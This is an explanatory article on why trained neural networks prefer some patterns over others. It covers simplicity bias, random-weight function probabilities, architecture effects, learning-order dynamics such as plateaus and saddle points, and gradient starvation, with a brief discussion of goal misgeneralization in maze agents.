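# How learned systems come to prefer some patterns over others

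## What it means for a learned system to prefer a pattern

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The examples nearly always contain more regularities than the task requires. The system learns some of them sooner than others, and it bases its decisions on some while ignoring others that would have worked as well. Researchers study this unevenness mostly in artificial neural networks, where it helps explain why networks can handle new inputs at all and why they sometimes fail in odd ways. It also bears on the more speculative question of whether a trained system can end up with something like a taste.

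Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into "A" and "B", and every A in its training set is a red circle and every B a blue square. Colour and shape are both *features* of these pictures, meaning properties of the input that a system can detect and use, and each predicts the label perfectly. Then someone shows the network a red square, which has the colour of an A and the shape of a B.

The training pictures fix the answer for two of the four combinations of colour and shape. The other two can each go either way, so exactly four rules fit:

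| Rule | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B |
| A if a circle | B | A |
| A only if red and a circle | B | B |
| A if red or a circle | A | A |

A million more red circles and blue squares would not eliminate any of these rules. Something besides agreement with the data must explain what the network does with the red square, and that something is called *inductive bias*. Gordon and desJardins start their survey of the idea from Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances".

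A learner with no bias could not choose an answer for the red square, because it would give the four rules equal weight and they would split two against two. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this result to all problems with two labels. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains the version that Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning the labels, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right. But real problems are not a random draw from all possible ones. Almost all random data are patternless (at most one string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself), whereas Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. A learner that prefers regular rules therefore has a good chance of predicting well on real data, though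 no guarantee on any particular task.

Some biases are hard limits. For example, a system that receives only grey pictures cannot use colour. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neural networks do well because of a softer bias, in which the network can represent almost any rule but prefers the simpler ones that fit the data. According to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), this preference can come from the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the starting weights, the optimisation algorithm, the training procedure and when it stops, any penalty on complicated solutions, and the choice of loss function.

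### How training arrives at a rule

A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Before training, a random number generator sets the weights, and the *random seed* is the number that starts the generator. The *loss* measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. The simplest loss is the share of pictures the network gets wrong, but in practice people use a smoother one that also takes into account how confident each answer was. *Gradient descent* calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

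Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, describe the red-square problem in terms of the weight settings at which the training loss is practically zero. Some of these settings compute the colour rule and some the shape rule, but none computes both, because the two rules classify the red square differently. Once gradient descent reaches either kind of setting, the loss is as low as it can go, and nothing in the training pictures pushes the weights towards the other kind.

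Language models are trained in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict a large body of text. In *post-training*, further examples and rewards shape how it behaves. A *reward* is a score for an outcome, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Rewards can be very sparse. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes a system trained in a maze game, where its only reward was 10 points for reaching the goal object.

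### Four things that "salient" can mean

Researchers call a feature salient, or say that a network prefers it, based on any of at least four measurements: whether the network learns the feature early, represents it strongly, relies on it, or chooses it.

We can find out which feature a network learns early by pausing training at intervals to test it. With the coloured shapes, we would give the network two outputs, one for colour and one for shape, and train it on pictures in which colour and shape vary independently. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ran a similar experiment on strings of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later,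 reaching perfect accuracy on both by the end.

Strength of representation concerns a network's internal activity, and researchers usually test it by decoding. They freeze the trained network, feed it pictures, and train a simple linear classifier to report a feature such as colour from that activity. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this with networks trained on pictures similar to the red circles and blue squares, but with seven colours matched one-to-one with seven shapes. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In some layers of one network, shape was harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

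A stricter measure runs in the other direction. It predicts the internal activity from the feature, and reports the share of the variation that the feature accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variation left over once the feature is known) / (total variation)

Decodability shows that the information is there. R² shows how much of the activity is about it.

Reliance concerns a network's outputs, and the red square is the natural test for it. Scimeca and colleagues score the network twice on all combinations of colour and shape, once with labels from the colour rule and once with labels from the shape rule. With two classes, a network that uses only colour gets 100% on the colour scoring and 50% on the shape scoring. Another test presents each cue alone. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network trained on images that carried both a symbol and a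 low-level pattern scored 96% on the pattern alone and 33% on the symbol alone, the same as a network that had never trained on symbols. The symbol was learnable, since a network trained on symbols alone reached 100%.

A system that acts can also show a preference through what it pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment in a simpler maze, trained over 1,000 agents, and counted how often each agent picked up one object before the other. They treated 80% as a full preference, because an agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time by accident. They also recorded how many steps the agent took (about 4 for a trained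 agent, 96 for a random one), since its choice says little about preference if it is wandering at random.

### Where these measurements disagree

These measurements often rise and fall together, but there are clear counterexamples, so one can't reliably stand in for the rest.

Learning a feature early only partly explains why a network represents it strongly. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a network to master the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap in R² narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Nor does strong representation show how much a network uses a feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), discussing the same experiment, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard feature for around 5%, although the network computed both without error. Someone who looked only at the largest patterns of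 activity would conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature. It is also possible to mistake a feature that can be decoded for one the network uses. Hermann and Lampinen could decode an easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label and useless to the network.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, distinguish two kinds of reliance: which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and how much accuracy it loses when a cue is removed. A network could follow colour whenever it conflicts with shape, as on a red square, and still sort grey pictures correctly by shape.

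It is hard to compare how much accuracy a network loses when different features are removed, because removing one may damage the picture more than removing another. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lost more accuracy when shape was disrupted than when texture was. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring (which removes texture) with warping (which disrupts shape) at settings that reduced the separation between categories by similar amounts, and found the reverse. Blurring impaired all five of the convolutional networks (a standard design for images) they tested more than warping did. Their damage index relies on hand-built image statistics, so it may not be definitive, but the reversal shows that the earlier ranking depended on how strongly each feature was disrupted.

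It can be hard to tell from an agent's choices which feature it prefers. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to colour, although it looks like a preference for shape. A yellow pixel is red and green at full strength, so an agent can find a yellow line by attending to either channel. In the green channel, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. As this account predicts, agents that favoured a green line over a red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, though the relationship explained only 56% of the variation and some agents did not fit it. The agents had learned something narrower than the experimenters' categories of "colour" and "shape".

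### Measures of simplicity

The commonest explanation of all these preferences is that networks favour what is simple. A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias of this sort, and the claim has no definite content until someone says how to measure simplicity. The main candidates are these:

- *Short program.* The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs it. Nobody can compute it in general, so researchers substitute estimates such as the size of a compressed file.
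- *Low frequency.* One can break a function into waves, as one breaks a sound into tones, and call it simple if slow waves dominate. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use a cheaper measure that tracks this closely: walk in a straight line from one training input to another and add up all the rises and falls in the output.
- *Few units.* A function is simple if a small, shallow network can compute it.
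- *Low sensitivity.* A function is simple if small changes to the input rarely change the output.

Some papers include in their definition of simplicity the number of training steps or examples a network needs to learn a feature. That number is a useful measure of difficulty, but including it makes "networks learn simple features first" true by definition.

Several of these measures plausibly rank colour as simpler than shape. Averaging the red channel over a picture takes a short program and very few units, while telling a circle from a square means comparing pixels in different places. But the measures don't always agree. A one-line program can check whether the number of ones in a string of 20 bits is odd or even, yet this rule has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any one bit flips the answer. A table that assigns a random answer to each of the 1,048,576 possible strings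 has no short program, but on average only about 10 of the 20 possible single-bit changes flip its answer. The odd-or-even rule is therefore much simpler than the table by program length, but more complex by sensitivity. The hard feature in the 32-bit experiment was a four-bit version of the odd-or-even rule, which was hard for the network despite its short formula.

Inductive bias also includes more than a preference for simplicity. Teney and colleagues changed the function that each unit in a network applies to its input, and on one set of images they got networks with the same measured complexity but different accuracy.

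### The questions in dispute

One dispute is about what determines which pattern a network prefers. *Shortcuts*, an article by three researchers in the magazine The Gradient, describes a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, because each shape appeared only in certain corners during training. Position was a *shortcut*, a feature that works on the training data and fails when conditions change. According to the article, position and shape were both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to favour either. Scimeca and colleagues, however, found that with simple drawn shapes, three quite different architectures all strongly preferred colour to the other cues, with little variation over ten random starts. They conclude that the preference comes from the nature of the cues.

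But networks do not always prefer colour to shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested a network trained on ImageNet by showing it an object alongside two others, one that matched its shape and one that matched its colour. The network's internal features grouped the object with the shape match 68% of the time. That network differed from those of Scimeca and colleagues in both design and training pictures, so the comparison does not show which of the two mattered.

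The details of training may also explain why a network prefers some patterns. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied only the size of the random starting weights. Under slow, plain gradient descent, every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. A well-tuned training recipe removed the difference. The architecture, the course of training and the data are therefore all possible explanations, and they may sometimes be compatible. Some researchers also propose a different kind of drive, towards material from which the learner can still improve.

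The other dispute is whether any of this can amount to taste or value. The maze agent pursued gems even though nobody had rewarded it for reaching them. This is a preference in the thin sense that the agent chose one thing over another when both were available. But retraining with a different random seed could change the choice, which depended largely on which colour channel the agent happened to use. An *emergent preference*, a stable tendency to choose that no one wrote into the training objective, would have to be more consistent when irrelevant details change. Systems that use language raise a further difficulty, because what they say they would choose (their *stated* preference) may differ from what they choose when they must act on the choice (their *revealed* preference).

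## The view that network architecture favours simple functions

One explanation is that networks prefer some patterns before they see any data. On this view, a network's architecture makes simple functions far more common than complex ones, and training mostly selects the common functions that fit the examples. If so, the bias should already be visible in networks with random weights.

### Why simple functions could be common

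Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute one particular function, which we can think of as a complete table of inputs and answers. Many settings produce the same table, since a tiny change to one weight usually leaves every answer as it was. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the tables get extremely unequal shares of the settings. The quantity they study is

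P(f) = the share of random weight settings that compute the function f

A large share of a network's possible weight settings might produce the same very simple function. Suppose a network answers "no" whenever the total at its final unit, including a constant the unit adds, is below zero. If that constant is negative enough, the network answers "no" to every input, almost regardless of its other weights. A function whose answers switch back and forth irregularly needs many weights to have the right values relative to one another, so few random settings produce it.

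Something similar is true of computer programs. If we write a program by flipping a coin for each bit, we have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular 10-bit program, but only about a 1 in a billion chance of producing a particular 30-bit one. Outputs that a short program can produce therefore appear much more often than outputs that need a long one.

### The experiment with seven binary inputs

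Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a network small enough for them to count functions directly. It took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passed them through two layers of 40 units, and output a single 0 or 1. The units were *ReLUs*, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Seven such inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. A function can assign either output to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the network could express almost all of them.

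They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and recorded which function each one computed. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be less than one in 10¹⁸. In fact some functions came up over and over. When they ranked the functions from commonest to rarest, the function at rank r had a probability close to

P = 1 / (128 × ln 2 × r)

By this formula, about 1.1% of all weight settings produce the most common function. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but this extrapolates the formula a long way, since ten billion draws provide little information about functions with probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰.

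To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of bits and calculated its *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which is based on how many distinct chunks a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the string. All the common functions had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Drawing the weights from different distributions made little difference. Probability also correlated with other measures of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function and its sensitivity to changes in the input. These measures are a useful check because Lempel-Ziv complexity depends partly on the order in which the inputs are listed, which is not a property of the function.

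Nobody can count functions this way for a network that takes photographs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues looked at the labels that random four-layer convolutional networks gave to 1,000 photographs and estimated how probable each set of labels was. The more probable sets were again simpler, here meaning that fewer of the photographs lay close to a boundary between classes.

### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

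The exponential fall matches a formula that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for a wide range of systems that turn inputs into outputs. For networks, the inputs are weight settings and the outputs are functions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the system but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand. The formula also describes how often random RNA sequences fold into particular shapes.

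It relies on five conditions, which Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet:

- The map from weights to functions must itself have a short description. "Load the weights and work out the answer for every input" is much shorter than a typical table of answers.
- There must be many more weight settings than functions.
- The number of functions must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear.
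- The map must not mainly produce outputs that look patternless but have a short program, like the digits of π. Compression would wrongly rate these as complex.

They consider the last condition the least understood. Their main evidence for it is that no function in the experiment had both high probability and high measured complexity.

Even when all five conditions hold, the argument shows only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. The claim that networks are biased therefore depends on the counting experiments. The formula also gives only an upper bound on probability, so a simple function can still be improbable. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs far below this bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, such outputs can't account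 for much of the total probability.

### What happens when the preference is weaker

Some property other than this bias could still explain why networks predict well. Changing the bias would help test this, but in ReLU networks it barely changes however the weights are drawn. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, avoided this problem by using *tanh* units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A tanh unit is almost linear for small inputs and acts like a switch for large ones. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution therefore makes the network's random functions more irregular, so the researchers varied the standard deviation of the random weights, σ, from 1 to 8.

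They trained ten-layer networks of this kind on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly. When the true function was simple, the networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors on the unseen rows than those with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks most often found a function simpler than the true one, while the σ = 8 networks typically found a more complex one. The gap in errors narrowed as the true function became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex functions.

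It may seem odd that the σ = 8 networks did so poorly, since they still had a strong bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, so even the simplest ones would turn up only about three times in 10¹⁴ draws. Complex functions took most of the probability because there are so many of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then

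total probability at complexity K ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel and each level of complexity gets about the same share of the probability, which is close to the measured result at σ = 1. If α were 0.9, all the functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be 256 times as probable as all those with a complexity of 20 bits. A slightly weaker bias can therefore greatly change what a network learns.

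Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern. Raising σ or adding layers increased errors on new images, and for the digits the experiments confirmed that a higher σ also made the random functions more complex. Deliberately mislabelling a quarter or half of the training digits, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased networks.

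One problem is that σ affects both how often random weights produce each function and where training starts, so larger starting weights could cause more errors by changing the course of training. The results of Das and colleagues suggest that this can happen. Mingard and colleagues also couldn't make the bias much stronger than usual, so their experiment tests only the effect of weakening it.

### Which parts of the design matter

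The tanh networks already show that not every architecture has the same preference. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied this more systematically. They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a regular grid of inputs, and measured complexity by wave frequency, by polynomial order and by compressibility. The three measures correlated closely. These were the effects of the main design choices:

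| Design choice | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at any depth and any size of weights |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian units | Rises steeply with depth and with the size of the weights |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's activity to a fixed average and spread) | No longer depends on the size of the weights |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Low for every type of unit tested, at any depth |
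| Multiplying internal signals together | Rises with depth and with the size of the weights, even with ReLUs |
| More units in each layer | No effect |

ReLUs are insensitive to the size of the weights because multiplying a ReLU's input by ten just multiplies its output by ten. The same change turns a tanh unit's gentle slope into a sharp step.

Teney and colleagues also designed a network with no preference between slow and fast waves. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs. So not all neural networks favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular partly because they produce a bias that suits real data.

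They also showed that these choices can affect which feature a trained network relies on. Each training image had a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and the correct output was a number proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. As with the red circles and blue squares, a network could do well by using either cue. They varied a constant that multiplied the input to every unit, which changes the preferred complexity of networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units. With a small constant, the networks relied on colour. As the constant increased, the networks became better at using the digit up to a point, then got worse.

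This complicates the conclusion of Scimeca and colleagues, who found that three architectures all preferred colour and attributed the preference to the cues themselves. ReLUs and similar units are very common, so three architectures that look quite different could still share the component that makes them prefer colour.

### Tasks that need complex functions

A preference for simplicity is a handicap when the right answer is complex. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers and report whether the remainder, after division by a fixed number, fell in the lower half of its range. Dividing by a smaller number makes the correct answer alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly in every version of the task, but worked on new examples only in the version with the slowest alternation. Some networks with other units solved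 every version once the experimenters tuned the multiplying constant. Others failed at every setting, so matching the complexity of the task was not enough.

In their 2025 study, Teney and colleagues searched for the best activation function, the function each unit applies to its input, instead of choosing one from a list. They represented it as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with that function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. The search rewarded accuracy rather than simplicity, so it could have moved either toward simplicity or away from it.

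For sorting images into classes, the search found almost no improvement over ReLUs. When it started from a ReLU, it produced a smoothed version much like one already in wide use. But when the network had to output the class as a number on a scale, using the same images, the new activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the resulting networks computed more complex functions. Learned activation functions also closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees across 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The simplicity bias of ordinary networks therefore seems well suited to classifying images, but not to every kind of problem.

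The best strength of simplicity bias varies even among image tasks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, by smoothing its activation functions or rescaling its layer normalisation. Models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from unfamiliar conditions, while models with a weaker one were more resistant to attacks that make tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Chang and colleagues measured the bias as the ratio between a model's sensitivity to coarse detail and its sensitivity to fine detail. In one network, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, but the rise-and-fall measure that Teney and colleagues used in 2025 hardly changed. The simplicity of a large model's function is therefore harder to judge than that of the seven-input network.

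### Perceptrons and transformers on parity

*Transformers*, the architecture behind most language models, use *attention*, which lets each position in a sequence draw on information from others. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with *multilayer perceptrons*, which are stacks of layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The task was a larger version of the odd-or-even rule. Each input was a string of d bits, and the label depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones.

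This design separates two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the correct answer in the training data, and Paren lowered it by flipping some of the labels. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature, and he lowered it by making the strings longer. The transformers performed better with flipped labels than the perceptrons, which often memorised them. On long strings the perceptrons performed better, especially with more data. They reliably learned the rule for 22 bits with 80,000 examples, compared with 16 bits with 8,000.

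Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias, but at least part of the difference is due to the speed of training. With 80,000 examples of 18-bit strings, the transformer did no better than chance after 10,000 training steps, even on its training examples. After 100,000 steps it had learned the rule perfectly. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptrons, and only the transformers used dropout and weight decay, two techniques that discourage memorisation. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the transformers' tolerance of noise comes from their architecture.

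Measurements on random weights don't clearly predict this result either. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues generated text from an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, and found it relatively compressible. Replacing the model's usual units with tanh or sine ones made the output more complex. Attention also multiplies internal signals together, which tends to increase complexity, while a transformer's residual connections and layer normalisation tend to reduce it. It isn't obvious that the net effect should be a stronger simplicity bias than a perceptron's.

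Parity is hard for networks, but both of Paren's architectures learned the 16-bit rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. They could have memorised those examples instead of learning the rule.

### From random weights to trained networks

The fact that a function is common among random weights doesn't establish that training will find it. Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point, rather than drawing weights at random until a setting fits, and it can reach functions that random draws would practically never produce, such as one that memorises random labels. The architectural view therefore depends on the assumption that, among the functions that fit the training data, training finds each one about as often as random sampling would.

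Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by training the seven-input network on 118 of the 128 rows, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit. They compared how often training found each function with its estimated probability under random weights. The two agreed closely, with some scatter, but the researchers had to use variants of gradient descent because the plain version didn't reach zero error. The random-weight probabilities came from a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide random network, and the match was much worse when they assumed a smaller spread of weights. In their image networks, the spread of the weights after training was about a tenth of the spread assumed in the model. They suggest that training may favour good solutions even more than random sampling does, and say that the assumption needs much more work.

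Mingard and colleagues made a more demanding test by predicting the complexity of what a trained network would learn. A function that gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of all rows has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of agreeing with m randomly chosen training rows. For a function that is wrong on 10% of rows, the chance of matching 64 training rows is only about 0.1%. The predicted share of trained networks at each level of complexity is then

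share at K ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

where P(K) is the total probability of functions with complexity K under random weights, and ε_K is the error of the most accurate functions at that level. The formula includes nothing about gradient descent. It still predicted the main trends across a thousand training runs, for both σ = 1 and σ = 8 and for several target functions and sizes of training set. This is the best reply to the worry that σ affects results only through the starting point, although the prediction is approximate and they couldn't calculate it for images.

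In another *Neural Redshift* experiment, Teney and colleagues took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function. Training still didn't produce a complex solution, so the bias doesn't seem to come only from starting near a simple one. But Das and colleagues' networks shared an architecture and still ended up with very different solutions, so the architecture can make some solutions much more likely than others without determining which one training finds.

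The random-weight argument works best for broad questions, such as why networks generalise at all. Mingard and colleagues say it doesn't explain the further gains from better training methods, and they expect much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to come from biases that the training algorithm adds. The argument also covers only the functions that networks have after training, so it can't explain why a network fits slow waves before fast ones during training, a tendency known as *spectral bias*.

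## The view that the order of learning decides

A network can also prefer a pattern because gradient descent reaches it first. This explanation requires that some patterns be faster to learn than others, and that the head start still matter at the end of training, since otherwise the slower patterns would catch up. Researchers have worked out the first condition exactly for very simple networks, but the second is less settled.

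### A strong pattern and a weak one

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that learns the properties of living things. Its input is an item, such as a canary, and its output is a list of properties, such as "can fly". The network has two layers of weights and is *linear*, which means its units only add up their weighted inputs. The second layer doesn't let a linear network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns.

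Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern separates animals from plants, and another separates birds from fish. Each has a strength, s, which measures how much of the correlation it accounts for, and the animal–plant pattern is the stronger of the two.

For a single pattern, the network acts like two weights in a row, a and b. The amount of the pattern that the network has learned is their product, u = ab, and training reduces the squared error ½(s − ab)². If the training steps are very small, the weights change at these rates:

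da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's growth depends on the other weight, because changing a makes no difference to the output if b is zero. Two weights that start equal stay equal, so u = a² and

du/dt = 2a × da/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor (s − u) is the amount still to learn. The factor u makes growth very slow at first, when the network has learned almost nothing, and faster as it learns more. The solution is an S-shaped curve, which starts at u₀ and gets halfway to s at time

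t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

If u₀ is 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 at about t = 1.04, when it has learned less than 1% of a pattern of strength 1. It has learned half of the weaker pattern at about t = 3.45. (The unit of time depends on the size of the training steps.)

With only one layer of weights, the equation is du/dt = s − u. Starting from zero, such a network has learned half of every pattern by about t = 0.69, whatever the pattern's strength. Unequal strengths in the data therefore produce a clear order of learning in this model only if the network also has a second layer.

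### Plateaus and sudden gains

In the same example, the network goes from 10% to 90% of the strong pattern between t = 0.76 and t = 1.31. It doesn't reach 10% of the weak one until t = 2.35. In between, the loss hardly changes, so someone watching it might conclude that training had finished. Then the loss falls again, although the training procedure hasn't changed.

Smaller starting weights make these plateaus longer. If u₀ is one millionth, the halfway times become 1.90 and 6.91, but each rise from 10% to 90% takes as long as before. Saxe and colleagues had already found exact solutions of this kind, with long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

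When the data form a hierarchy, the broad distinctions are the strong patterns, so the network learns them first. It separates animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network showed the same sequence.

The network also makes mistakes as it learns. After it has learned to tell animals from plants, but before it can tell birds from fish, it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly. Learning the bird–fish pattern corrects this. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to false beliefs that children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones. Their one-layer network never makes such errors, because its prediction for each property moves steadily towards the right answer.

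### Adding one unit at a time

When u is exactly zero, the equation gives no growth, even though the error is large. A *saddle point* is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. Gradient descent slows down near saddle points, which is why the loss has plateaus.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025, for ICLR 2026) extends this account to other kinds of network. It starts from the fact that a large network can imitate a smaller one. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached the best solution it can. A network with 100 units can compute the same function with the weights of the other 99 set to zero, and its gradient will also be zero there, although better solutions exist. A large network can also imitate a smaller one when some of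 its units have identical weights. Those units receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit.

A large network can therefore spend long periods acting like a small one. Each time it leaves a saddle point, it brings one or a few more units into use, the loss falls, and its function becomes more complex. What counts as "simple" depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | A simpler solution has |
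|---|---|
| Linear | Lower rank (fewer independent patterns linking inputs to outputs) |
| ReLU | Fewer kinks (places where the slope of the output changes) |
| Convolutional | Fewer kernels (small filters that scan the image) |
| Attention | Fewer heads (attention operations that run side by side) |

Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why a network learns one piece before the next. In linear networks, the reason is the data, because all the units grow fastest in the direction of the strongest pattern, as in the canary example. In a simplified form of attention, the reason is the random starting weights. A unit there grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², so a small lead becomes a very large one. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is only at about 0.04. According to Zhang and colleagues, the data-driven process produces low-rank weights,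 where the units share a few directions, and the other produces sparse weights, where a few units are large and the rest are near zero.

This distinction led to predictions that could be tested in simulations. Giving all the patterns equal strength removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units made little difference to linear networks but sped up learning in the attention model, because having more random starting values leaves smaller gaps between the largest ones.

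The account is less complete for the networks people use in practice. Zhang and colleagues analysed weight growth in detail only for two-layer linear and quadratic networks. For ReLU networks they rely on general theorems about saddle points and on simulations. They expect that tanh networks don't generally move from saddle to saddle, even though these networks also start by learning a single pattern.

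Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle point when it starts from very small weights. Along the fastest way out, a single pattern dominates the later layers, more strongly the deeper the layer, though the first few layers can be more complicated. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that such a network goes on to visit a series of saddle points.

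### Gradient starvation

The canary network eventually learns every pattern in full, because each pattern explains a different part of the output. The order of learning therefore affects which mistakes the network makes halfway through training, but not the final result. But when several patterns explain the same part of the output, the one learned earlier can keep its advantage permanently.

The red circles and blue squares are an example. Suppose colour and shape each have their own pair of weights leading to the output, and the colour signal is four times as strong as the shape signal. Let p be the contribution of colour and q the contribution of shape, which together should add up to 1. The equations are then

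dp/dt = 8p(1 − p − q)

dq/dt = 2q(1 − p − q)

Both contributions stop growing when their sum reaches 1. If they both start at 0.001, training ends with p at about 0.994 and q at about 0.006, so the network classifies a red square almost entirely by colour. The exact split depends on how the network is connected. If both features pass through the same hidden unit, shape contributes about 6%, still far too little to outweigh colour.

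*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, describing how the most frequent features slow the learning of less frequent ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory for *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is how strongly the network favours the correct answer. The gradient from that example is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). For the coloured shapes, this works as follows:

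1. At the start, m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Every red circle pushes the network to learn both colour and shape.
2. The colour weights grow faster because the colour signal is stronger, and this raises m.
3. By the time m reaches 5, the factor has fallen to 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of its original value. It applies to the whole example, so the push to learn shape has shrunk by the same proportion, although the network has learned very little about shape.

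With cross-entropy the gradient never quite reaches zero, so the network can still learn shape, but extremely slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's final response to j. In symbols,

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

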